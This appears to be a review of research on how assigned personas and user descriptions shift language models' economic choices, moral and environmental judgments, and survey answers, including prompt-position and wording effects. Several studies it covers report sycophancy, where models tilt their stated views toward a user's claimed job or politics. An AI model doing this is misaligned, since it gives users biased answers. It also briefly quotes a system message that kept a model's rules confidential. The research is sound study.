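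Longer instructions did worse than the single sentence. In a test on three of the preference questions, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not improve the answers. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human mistakes, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points compared with the short persona. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information hinders the models. Or the detailed summary of human mistakes may have led the models to imitate them, despite the instruction.

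The personas also affected how the models described their own answers. The rational investor persona raised the share of answers that the models labeled analytical, rather than intuitive, by 11 percentage points, and the retail investor persona lowered it by 8. When the researchers adjusted for this label and for the models' stated confidence, most of the personas' effect on preferences disappeared. They take this as evidence that personas work by changing how the model reasons. But a model told to be a rational investor might call its answer analytical because that fits the role.

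### "You are a CFO" and "I am a CFO"

Many beliefs, such as whether a price rise is fair, have no correct answer, so they can't be used to measure rationality. Horton and colleagues found that giving a model a political label changed its judgments of fairness far more than changing the size of the price rise did. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects on environmental attitudes and also tested labels that described the user instead of the model.

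The study used 17 statements from a German government survey. Seven measure "affect", or emotional reactions, such as anger at Germany's failure to meet its climate targets. The other ten measure what the survey calls "cognition", which covers judgments, such as whether the economy needs more growth even if it harms the environment, rather than factual knowledge. Each set produces a score from 0 to 10, with higher scores indicating greener views. Without a persona, 19 of the 31 models scored higher than the average German on both.

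The researchers tested 11 identities on three models. Six were roles: a sustainability manager, a chief financial officer (CFO), an environmental and social justice campaigner, an economically liberal politician, a startup founder and a scientist. They wrote each role in both the second person ("You are the CFO of a large corporation") and the first person ("I am the CFO of a large corporation"). The other five identities, written only in the first person, consisted of views typical of groups in the German population, from committed environmentalists to people who think that fear of climate change is exaggerated.

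To measure how far a role moved a model from its default, Kunkel and colleagues used the distance

d = √[(change in affect)² + (change in cognition)²]

For example, if a role lowers affect by 1.2 points and cognition by 1.6, the distance is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2. The table gives the average distance over the six roles.

| Model | "You are a ..." | "I am a ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.03 | 1.63 |
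| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

The personas mostly shifted the models' answers in predictable directions. The campaigner made all three models' answers greener, and the liberal politician tended to make them less green. The CFO and the startup founder had smaller effects, often making the answers less green.

The "I" form gives the role to the user, so the user is the CFO and the model is still an assistant. Surprisingly, it still shifted GPT-5.2's answers more than half as far as the "You" form did, and it shifted Claude's further. Kunkel and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its stated views to the user's. If they are right, someone who mentions their job before asking about climate policy may get an answer that leans towards what people in that job supposedly believe.

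However, the survey's wording makes this interpretation uncertain. Many statements are in the first person, such as one that begins "It worries me when I think about". If a user says "I am a CFO" and then asks the model to rate that statement, "me" could mean the CFO, and the model may be predicting the user's answer rather than changing its own. The experiments by Argyle and colleagues did not have this ambiguity because GPT-3 was continuing a text written in the first person, so "I" always meant the person whose answer it was completing.

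Kunkel and colleagues use the "I" form in two ways. With the six roles, they count a large shift as a sign of sycophancy. With the five population groups, they measure how closely the model's answers match the group's real ones, as though the model were meant to answer as a member. Even the best model, Grok, missed the groups' actual positions by an average of 1.95 points, about as far as the "You" roles moved it from its default.

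In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by having 13 models write commentary on short policy news items. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine American political types, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Others included a first-person argument for the left or the right, without saying who was making it. Some included both, and some included neither. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored each commentary from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

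Both the user's identity and the user's opinion shifted the commentaries, but a model that responded strongly to one did not necessarily respond strongly to the other. When a prompt contained both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. A model given only the user's identity has to infer what the user believes before it can agree. This inference is fairly easy for the political types, though, because their descriptions include political leanings as well as demographics.

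Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own, to test whether it would reduce the user's influence. The persona changed the model's starting position but had little effect on how far the user then moved it. A centrist persona may therefore make an assistant's answers more centrist on average, but the answers will probably still vary with the user's politics.

### Moral judgments under a hundred personas

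Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separated variation between personas from variation when the same persona answers again. A single measure can mix the two. For example, Gemma 3's high R² in the dictator game could reflect large differences between personas, consistent answers from each persona, or both.

Fifteen models answered every question in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times as each of 100 personas, at a temperature of 0.1. The questionnaire's 30 questions cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 5.

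Moral susceptibility, S, measures how much the answers differ between personas. For each question, Costa and colleagues took each persona's average answer and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. S is the mean of these standard deviations across the 30 questions. Moral robustness, R, measures how consistently a persona answers. It is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a persona's repeated answers to the same question.

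Suppose two personas answer one question repeatedly. A monk answers 4 half the time and 5 half the time, and a punk singer always answers 1. Their averages are 4.5 and 1, so S is 1.75. The standard deviations of their answers are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25, so R is 1 / 0.25 = 4.

The table shows the results for seven of the models. The middle column gives 1 / R, which is easier to interpret than R because it is in points on the questionnaire's scale.

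| Model | Robustness (R) | Variation within a persona (1 / R) | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Robustness depended heavily on model family, which explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of R. The two Claude models were by far the most robust, the GPT and Gemini models were in the middle, and the Llama, DeepSeek and Grok models were the least robust. The ratio between the extremes was about 33 to 1, but the absolute differences were small, since even DeepSeek V3's repeated answers typically varied by only about a third of a point.

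Susceptibility varied much less, with the highest value only 1.6 times the lowest, and it had almost no correlation with robustness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave nearly the same answer every time it played a given persona, but its answers changed between personas about as much as other models' did. In all 15 models, answers varied more than twice as much between personas as within one, so the persona clearly affected the moral judgments.

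Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, when each company trains its model to be a helpful assistant. They attribute susceptibility mainly to pre-training on large amounts of text, which is broadly similar across companies. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not compare any model before and after post-training. The evidence that family doesn't affect susceptibility is also weak. Family explained 54% of the variation in susceptibility. This was not statistically significant, but 15 models in six families are too few to rule out a real difference.

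Some personas also changed scores much more than the averages suggest. Without a persona, the models gave authority an average score of 2.55. One persona raised it to 4.58, and another lowered it to 1.64. In 13 of the 15 models, scores for care changed less than scores on the questionnaire as a whole, possibly because the average for care was already 4.11 out of 5 without a persona, which left little room for an increase.

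Costa and colleagues did not compare the personas with real people, so these results do not show that the personas answer as the people they describe would. High robustness could even be evidence that they do not, since people who fit the same short description often disagree about morality.

### Do beliefs about facts move less than attitudes?

The results so far suggest that personas change moral judgments more than economic forecasts, but no study here tests this directly. The closest comparison is between the moral questionnaire and the European forecasts, which both used personas from Persona Hub. The personas changed moral judgments considerably and inflation forecasts hardly at all. But the forecasting personas were neutral experts given the same data, while the moral personas were not filtered for neutrality or expertise. The two studies also used different models.

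In Kunkel and colleagues' study, the models' affect scores fell when the user claimed to belong to one of the two groups that oppose environmental policy, but their cognition scores did not always fall. The cognition statements are themselves opinions, so these results provide little evidence about factual beliefs. Zarifhonarvar's partisan inflation forecasts suggest that a persona can change a model's factual beliefs when the people the persona describes are known to hold different ones.

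Even an otherwise fair comparison of how much personas change opinions and factual answers would have to account for how certain the model was to begin with, since the same shift in log odds changes a near-certain answer by fewer percentage points. If a persona lowers the log odds by 1.0, agreement with an opinion falls from 60% to about 36%, but a factual answer that the model gave 99.9% of the time falls only to 99.7%. Factual answers may therefore appear to change less mainly because models are more certain of them. If so, personas could considerably change factual answers to questions with little evidence.

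## Does it matter where in the prompt the persona stands?

A persona can appear in the system message or the user message, or it can emerge from earlier turns of a conversation. Chat models learn to treat the same words differently depending on where they appear. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI described a training method called the instruction hierarchy, which uses example conversations with conflicting messages to teach the model to follow the higher-ranked one. The system message outranks the user's and covers the whole conversation, while a user's request usually concerns only the next answer.

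These differences matter less in a typical economic experiment than in a product. The ranking applies when instructions conflict, and Kayla's biography doesn't conflict with a request to divide $510. Persistence makes no difference when the conversation ends after one answer. Position could still matter, because a model may have learned that system text describes what it should be, while user text describes the person it is talking to. Moving the persona also changes which words are next to it.

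### The same personas in two places

Cook and colleagues put their 60 biographies in the system message in some prompts and in the user message in others. Their regression with persona fixed effects also estimates how much the offer changes with the biography's location.

| Model | Location coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.185 | 0.006 |
| Phi-4 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
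| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.005 | 0.010 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | −0.009 | 0.015 |

Offers run from 0 to 1, so Gemma 3's coefficient is a change of 18.5% of the pot, or about $94 out of $510. That is a lot for a model that offers nothing without a persona. Phi-4's coefficient is worth about $15 and is only weak evidence of an effect, because testing seven models makes it more likely that at least one coefficient will be significant by chance. The other five coefficients are not statistically significant, and their standard errors make a change of more than about four percentage points unlikely.

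The paper doesn't state which location is the reference category, so the signs alone don't show which one produced larger offers. It does report that Gemma 3 responded more to personas in the system message. If "responded more" means that its offers moved further from zero, the system message is the reference, and moving the persona to the user message lowered the offer by 18.5 points. This reading is more likely, but the phrase could also mean that offers differed more between personas. Personas explained 70% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers when placed in the system message and 50% when placed in the user message, but these percentages are possible with either sign.

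The persona's position in the prompt mattered most in the one model that responded strongly to personas. A model that barely responds to a biography will probably barely respond to it in either position, so the five null results provide little evidence about how position would affect a model that does respond.

The instruction hierarchy may not explain Gemma 3's result either. Gemma 3's standard chat format has no system role and puts any system text at the start of the first user message. If Cook and colleagues used that format, the prompt had no label marking the persona as privileged. The effect would then have come from the order of the text or the words around it.

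### Telling the model who the user is

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the position of a description in the prompt matters, using six commercial models, all now old. The descriptions were of the person talking to the model, so the results bear only indirectly on what happens when a model is told to *be* someone. They covered 50 demographic identities, drawn mostly from the categories that European data protection law treats as sensitive, such as ethnicity, religion, political opinion and health. In one condition, the system message described the user. In another, the user message began with a statement such as "I am a Christian".

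In the first experiment, each model wrote a 200-word description of all 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences. A separate program scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. For each described group j, the researchers calculated

Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the negativity of the description written for audience i. If the description of centrists scores 0.7 for its harshest audience and 0.1 for its mildest, B is 0.6. The researchers averaged B over the 50 groups and subtracted the average for the user message from the average for the system message. A positive difference means that the descriptions varied more with the audience when the system message named it.

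| Developer | Smaller model | Difference | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | −0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |

The system message had the larger effect in every model except GPT-4o mini, and the gap was wider in each developer's larger model. The gap was smaller when the prompt only implied the identity through tastes, habits and values, at 0.166 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.042 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. B depends only on the two most extreme of the 50 audiences, so a single odd description can change it considerably.

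The bigger problem is that the prompts differed in more than position. The system version also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user version did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system message assigned it a socialist persona, but gave a neutral account of centrist views when the user claimed to be a socialist. The added instruction could explain this difference even if position had no effect.

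Under this instruction, the models also sometimes took on the identity they were supposed to address, beginning answers with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition, I understand". This happened mostly in the smaller models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses a cleaner design with three separate prompts. The first tells the model that the user is from a country, the second asks it to answer as a person from that country, and the third asks it to predict such a person's answer. The first prompt doesn't explicitly invite the model to adapt to the user.

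### Ranking who gets help

Neumann and colleagues' second experiment is closer to an economic choice. The models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, which included loans, housing vouchers, scholarships and organ transplants. Each case had a stronger claim than the default on one attribute. In the transplant scenario, for example, one patient had a critical need, another was an excellent match and a third had waited longer than usual.

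The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ. Without ties, τ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the four cases A, B, C, D when the user claimed to be Black, and A, C, B, D when the system message identified the user as Black. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and differ only on B and C, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The system message also made the model answer in a caricature of Black American speech.

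In five of the six models (all but Claude 3.5 Haiku), explicit identities moved the rankings further from the no-identity baseline when they were in the system message than when they were in the user message. In the larger models, implicit hints moved the rankings further when they were in the user message. The paper plots the average values of τ but doesn't list them, so the size of these differences is hard to judge.

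The researchers also compared the system and user rankings with each other and found disagreement in every model. Comparing each ranking only with the baseline could miss this, because two rankings can be equally far from the baseline and still disagree. Suppose the baseline is A, B, C, D, one placement swaps A and B, and the other swaps C and D. Each ranking has a τ of 0.67 with the baseline, but the two have a τ of only 0.33 with each other.

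Almost any change to the prompt would probably cause some disagreement, because the cases were often close and the models ran at temperature zero, where a tiny change in the scores can reverse an order. A comparison with harmless rewordings would have shown how much of the disagreement came from position. The results also don't show that any group would receive less help, because the cases never mentioned the candidates' demographics. The rankings changed with who was asking rather than with who needed the loan or the organ.

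### A profile or a conversation

A model can also learn about a user from conversation, since people reveal their age or job as they talk. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors*, compared profiles with conversations in six open models. They had GPT-4o play 1,000 fictional employees, each in a conversation about career advice. The tested models then answered 18 questions about work values on a scale from 1 to 5, after reading either the employee's profile or the conversation.

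With both sources, most models' answers differed more between users who were further apart in age or education. But the two sources often led to different answers for the same user. The researchers measured this gap as the average number of points that answers would have to move on the five-point scale to turn one set into the other. They compared it with the gap between answers based on a profile and answers based on a randomly chosen stranger's conversation.

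| Model | Ratio (same user / random pair) | Same user | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.978 | 0.305 | 0.312 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.951 | 0.214 | 0.225 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.926 | 0.176 | 0.190 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.922 | 0.118 | 0.128 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.896 | 0.112 | 0.125 |

A ratio of 1 means that a user's profile and conversation produced answers no more alike than those of two strangers. Even QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reduced the gap by only about 10%. Zhong and colleagues attribute the reduction to its reasoning, which repeatedly returned to the user's attributes. But the ratios alone can't prove that the models lost track of the user. If a model gives nearly everyone the same answers, strangers' answers will also be alike and the ratio will be close to 1.

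The measure could also miss disagreements, because it compares how often a model chose each number across all 18 questions, not its answer to each question. A model that answered 1 and then 5 after the profile, but 5 and then 1 after the conversation, would appear perfectly consistent. The conversations also contained less demographic information than the profiles. Human raters gave 50 of the conversations an average score of 3.64 out of 5 for how many attributes they mentioned. Some of the inconsistency therefore comes from missing facts rather than from where the facts appeared.

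### Position in newer models

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested whether position matters in more recent models, using writing rules instead of personas. The models wrote a short essay while following up to 160 rules, such as including or avoiding particular words. The rules were either in the system message or at the start of the user message, with the system message left empty.

When 160 rules were moved to the user message, the share that the model followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 5.1 points for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. It fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 1.8 points for a smaller Qwen model. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

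A persona is usually a single instruction, so these numbers don't predict how much moving it would change an offer in the dictator game. They do undermine the assumption that the system message always has the stronger effect. The direction of the effect differed even between two Qwen models, so a result about position in one model doesn't reliably predict the result in another.

### What users and auditors can't see

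A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system message that its customers never see. The model's developer may have added instructions that the company can't see either. Asking the model about hidden instructions is unreliable. Neumann and colleagues cite a system message that Microsoft suggested to its customers. It told the model to decline such questions because its rules were "confidential and permanent".

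Hidden descriptions of users could affect how much real customers spend. In the hotel experiment by Reusens and colleagues, a short description of the user greatly changed how much the models would spend. A travel site could add such a description based on a guess about the customer. Customers would see the recommendation but not the guess, so they would have no reason to correct the guess.

Hidden text can change an answer wherever it stands in the prompt, so this problem would exist even if position had no effect on the model. But the system message makes the problem harder for users to fix, because it applies to every turn and takes priority over what they write. A user who suspects the assistant is using the wrong budget for them can say so, but the model may still follow the developer's description.

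Neumann and colleagues argue that audits of AI systems should include system messages. An auditor would need to test the full product with its hidden messages in place, then remove or change the description of the user and compare the advice. Reading the messages wouldn't be enough, because the same description may have different effects depending on the model and where it appears in the prompt. Testing the underlying model with the auditor's own system message could also miss these effects.

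### What experimenters should report

A paper that only mentions "a persona prompt" omits information readers need to interpret or repeat the experiment. The simplest remedy is to publish every message in full and in order, including any default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The default matters because experiments that put the persona in the user message can still differ in their system message. Neumann and colleagues kept the default there, while Eliav left the system message empty. For models without a system role, the paper should also describe how the software combined the messages. If the persona comes from an earlier conversation, the paper should include that conversation.

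A test of position should move the same words from one message to the other and change nothing else. To learn whether position affects roles and audience descriptions differently, an experimenter could test "You are a student" and "The user is a student" separately in each message, which makes four prompts. The paper should then report the average answer for each prompt and for a prompt with neither description, and name the reference category in any regression. It should also report how much the answers differ between personas in each position, since the average can stay the same while those differences change.

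If testing both positions is too expensive, the conclusion should apply only to the one tested. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that defensible design choices can dramatically change estimates from silicon samples. An experimenter who tries several positions and reports only the one whose results best match human data would make the persona look more accurate than it is.

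## How much does the wording of a persona change the result?

Researchers describe the same kind of person in very different words. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, a University of Mannheim study, reviewed 47 papers that simulate people with language models and found that their prompts differed mainly in how they assigned the role and how they conveyed race and gender. A direct prompt tells the model who it is, a third-person prompt tells it to think of someone, and an interview prompt has it continue a conversation in which the person has already answered some questions. Prompts conveyed race and gender by naming the group (explicit), giving a title and surname (name), or listing each category with its value (structured).

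Combining these choices gives nine prompt types. The table shows them for a Hispanic woman. Every prompt also includes a statement that she lives in the United States, which the table omits.

| | Explicit | Name | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "You are a Hispanic woman" | "You are a person named Ms. Garcia" | "You are a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'" |
| Third person | "Think of a Hispanic woman" | "Think of a person named Ms. Garcia" | "Think of a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'" |
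| Interview | Earlier answers include "I am a woman" and "I am Hispanic" | An earlier answer gives the name Ms. Garcia | Earlier answers include "My gender is 'female'" |

Third-person prompts ask how the persona would answer a question, so the model predicts someone's answer instead of answering in character. Direct prompts were the most common, appearing in 30 of the 47 papers. Fourteen papers used the third person and only four used an interview.

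### Which wording brings the answers closest to people's?

The Mannheim team gave 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The personas were men and women who were White, Black, Asian or Hispanic. Each prompt type came in two phrasings, such as "You are a" and "Act as a", and the name prompts used ten surnames for each racial or ethnic group. This made 57,600 prompts, 48,000 of them with surnames. The team compared the probability a model gave to each possible answer with the answers of the real group.

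They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance. Turning one set of answers into another means moving probability between answers. The distance is the smallest possible total when each amount moved is multiplied by how far it moves.

Suppose the possible answers are "agree", "neither" and "disagree", at positions 0, ½ and 1. Among people, 50% agree, 30% say neither and 20% disagree. If a model's figures are 60%, 30% and 10%, then 10% of the probability has to move the full length of the scale, so the distance is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. If a model always agrees, 30% has to move halfway and 20% all the way, so the distance is 0.3 × ½ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35.

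In the study, random answers had an average distance of 0.25 from people's answers. The best model, OLMo 2 7B, had a distance of about 0.12 with the explicit and structured interviews and about 0.14 with the other seven prompt types. Those seven included the interview with a surname, so names did not bring this model's survey answers closer to people's.

The interview format significantly reduced the distance in four of the five models, by 0.006 to 0.019. The choice of group had a larger effect, with distances 0.030 to 0.041 lower for Black personas than for White ones. Switching between the two phrasings of a prompt changed the distance by at most 0.006.

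These differences are small, so no wording brought the models' answers much closer to people's than the others did. The answers may still have varied a lot with the wording, because two prompts can produce quite different answers that are equally far from people's.

Two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse on average than random answers. In 88% of cases, Llama put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single answer. This was often the group's most common answer, but real groups are rarely so united. In the invented example, a model that always agrees picks the most common answer but has a distance of 0.35, compared with 0.15 for a model that gives each answer an equal chance. Rewording the persona as an interview made no significant difference for Llama.

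### Wording matters more in free text

The same changes in wording had much larger effects when the models described themselves in their own words. This test also included Middle Eastern and nonbinary personas. The study counted "marked" words, which appear significantly more often in descriptions of a group than in those of White or male personas. Many of these words were stereotypes, such as "resilience" for Black personas. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used about 14 fewer marked words with surnames than with explicit labels, and about 12 fewer with an interview than with a direct instruction.

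The wording could change the language of the answer. All the prompts were in English, but when explicit prompts told OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, it wrote 99% of its self-descriptions in another language. The figure was 72% when the prompt said "You are" and zero when it used an interview format or a surname.

The team recommends the interview format, although it generally made models more likely to abandon the persona and answer as an AI assistant. With some combinations of wording and group, Gemma 3 did so every time. Replacing "a Black man" with a surname makes race less obvious, but it can also change what else the model infers about the person. Some surnames associated with Black Americans led models to describe people living in France, such as a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris.

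### Player A or Player A's adviser

In an economic game, changing a few words can matter more than adding a biography. Cook and colleagues presented three versions of the dictator game before adding any personas. In the adviser version, the model helps Player A choose how much to offer Player B. In the third-person version, the prompt describes the same two players and adds "You are Player A". In the first-person version, the money "must be divided between us", so the other player is the user.

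Each model gave about 120 answers across the three versions. The table shows the estimated offer in the adviser version and how many percentage points the other two versions added to it. The standard errors of these changes are between 0.8 and 2.1 points, except for Gemma 3, whose offer never varied.

| Model | Offer as adviser | Change as Player A | Change in first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1% | +43.4 | +45.3 |
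| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8% | +42.9 | +15.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7% | +45.5 | +23.5 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 29.8% | +14.5 | +6.3 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5% | +12.1 | −0.3 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6% | +5.0 | +4.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5% | 0.0 | +18.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3% | +0.7 | −2.4 |
| Phi-4 | 52.3% | −7.4 | +1.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Llama 4 Scout and both Mistral Small models recommended giving away almost nothing as advisers, but gave away between 44% and 51% as Player A. For Mistral Small 3.2, the difference was 45 percentage points, while the 60 biographies explained less than 6% of the variation in its offers.

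The near-zero offers under the adviser prompt may come from its stated goal rather than from the role of adviser. That prompt tells the model that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible, while the other two prompts state no objective. The results therefore don't establish that these models are selfish when advising others and generous when playing for themselves. Testing an adviser with no stated goal and a Player A told to get as many points as possible would separate the two explanations.

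The first-person and third-person versions are easier to compare because neither states a goal. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 44% in the third person but only 16% in the first person. Llama 4 Maverick's offer rose from 1.5% to 19.5%, and Llama 4 Scout's hardly changed. If the difference came only from trying to please the user, offers should have been higher in the first-person version, where the user receives the money, but both Mistral Small models offered less. The third-person prompt also calls the situation a "bargaining game", which might raise offers by evoking the ultimatum game, but neither explanation fits every model.

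In the pie game, where half is the best offer for both a selfish player and a fair one, the same three versions changed no model's offer by more than about four points. The wording therefore mattered most when the selfish and fair offers differed, which is also when a researcher is most likely to want a persona to determine the outcome.

The choice of version also affects what the model offers before a persona is added. As Player A, Mistral Small 3.2 already offers about half without a persona, so one meant to make it fairer would have little to change. Kayla's first-person prompt leaves more room for such a persona to have an effect.

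### Measuring how a persona effect changes

The experiments so far compare wordings one at a time. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested whether effects measured with one prompt or model predict those in another. They used 57 attributes, including age, religion, risk tolerance and sleep quality, each expressed in short statements such as "You accept moderate risk."

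The experiment covered seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version of it trained further as an assistant. Each prompt contained four worked examples, followed by a persona statement, a situation and two options, A and B. The situations called for an opinion, a decision or a judgment of someone's behaviour.

The effect of an attribute is the difference it makes to the log odds of choosing A:

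d = ln[P(A) / P(B)] under one value − ln[P(A) / P(B)] under another value

For instance, if a persona who accepts risk chooses A with 73% probability and a cautious one with 50%, the effect is about 1.0.

A gain is the number that multiplies this effect when something else changes, such as the model's training or the wording of the prompt. If the effect is x before the change, the predicted effect afterwards is

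ŷ = g × x

A gain of 2 doubles the effect and a gain of 0.5 halves it. If training only made a model more or less responsive to personas in general, one gain would fit all 57 attributes. If training changed the model's response to some attributes more than others, separate gains would predict better.

### Do the gains predict answers to new questions?

With enough separate gains, almost any set of answers will appear to follow a pattern. Zhou and colleagues therefore estimated the gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. They compared a single gain for everything with 171 gains, one for each attribute in each of the three kinds of question. The score was

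Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

where y is the actual effect. The sums weight the attributes and questions so that no category dominates. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than assuming that the persona has no effect.

Multiplying the base model's effects by a single gain gave scores between 0.62 and 0.79 for the trained models, so most of the effect on a new question could be predicted from that gain and the base model's answers to the question. Separate gains raised the score by 0.031 in OLMo 3 and 0.013 in Qwen2.5. In the other five pairs, the change was not statistically significant after correcting for testing seven pairs, though it was positive in four of the five.

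Even OLMo 3's typical prediction error fell by only about 4%. But the improvement also appeared with a chat format, with the options in reverse order, and on another set of new questions, so it was probably not an accident of the original test.

### Training strengthens some attributes and weakens others

After training, the average effect of a persona was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the model pair. The change also differed between attributes. In OLMo 3, the first stage of assistant training, in which the model learns from example answers, strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and kind of question, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of question.

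A later stage, direct preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the three model families with data on both stages, it changed the effects more evenly than the first stage did. Scaling all the effects by a single factor removed 69–78% of the error that came from assuming no change, compared with 3–37% for the first stage.

Zhou and colleagues found large changes when they compared models before and after assistant training, which complicates Costa and colleagues' suggestion that susceptibility to personas comes mainly from pre-training. However, the two studies used different measures, and training can greatly increase a difference in log odds without changing an average rating much. Still, a developer who updates a model can't assume that its personas will work as before, or that their effects will all grow or shrink together.

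### Rewording the prompt and changing the examples

The most useful test for someone with a single finished model requires no base model. Zhou and colleagues measured persona effects in six trained models with the original prompt, then again after changing either its wording or its four examples. The new wording described the persona in the third person, as the profile of a survey respondent, and asked for the respondent's choice. The table shows how well the original effects predicted the new ones on new questions. "Unchanged" leaves the original effects as they were, "one gain" multiplies them all by the same number, and "separate" uses the 171 gains.

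| Model | Wording: unchanged | Wording: one gain | Wording: separate | Examples: unchanged | Examples: one gain | Examples: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.826 | 0.832 | 0.842 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.702 | 0.782 | 0.803 |
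| Llama 3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 | 0.750 | 0.771 | 0.787 |
| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.809 | 0.828 |

In five of the six models, the original effects predicted the reworded ones fairly well without any adjustment. For Qwen3, the score was only 0.279 without adjustment but rose to 0.810 when the effects were rescaled by a single gain, so the new wording kept the pattern of effects but greatly changed their size. A researcher who tested only one wording of the Qwen3 prompt would have badly misjudged how responsive the model was.

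After rewording, separate gains predicted the effects better than a single gain in all six models, and significantly better in four. The separate gains still left between 16% and 25% of the squared size of the effects unexplained, so some of the changes from rewording were specific to the question.

Changing only the examples often did little harm. Four of the six models needed almost no adjustment, though OLMo 3's score rose from 0.702 to 0.782 once the researchers rescaled its effects. The researchers also tested whether the pattern of gains between a base model and its trained version held when the prompt changed. When only the examples changed, in four of the six pairs the old pattern still predicted better than a single gain. After rewording, it did so only for Qwen3, and it did worse than a single gain for OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1.

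In a separate test of 16 psychological and emotional attributes, gains learned with the persona in one country also improved predictions for other countries in all five models tested. The prompts for all five countries were in English, so this doesn't show that the gains would remain useful if the prompts were translated.

### Why a predictable effect may not carry over

Gains can predict results on new questions with one prompt and still fail to do so with another. The model and wording stay the same when only the questions change, so their contribution to the gain does too. A gain can therefore be stable for one combination of model and prompt without being a property of the attribute itself.

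Comparing the gains directly can hide this problem. Suppose that with one wording of the persona, training multiplies the effect of risk tolerance by 1.1 and that of religion by 0.9, and that with another wording the two gains are swapped. The lists of gains, (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), look almost the same, with an uncentered correlation (one computed without first subtracting each list's average) of 0.98. But using the first list to predict the second gives an error of 0.2 for each attribute, while ignoring the differences between attributes and using a gain of 1 for both gives an error of only 0.1.

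In the real data, the uncentered correlations between gains under the original and changed prompts were 0.97 to 0.99. After Zhou and colleagues subtracted the averages, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. The uncentered correlations were high mostly because training had strengthened nearly everything in both cases.

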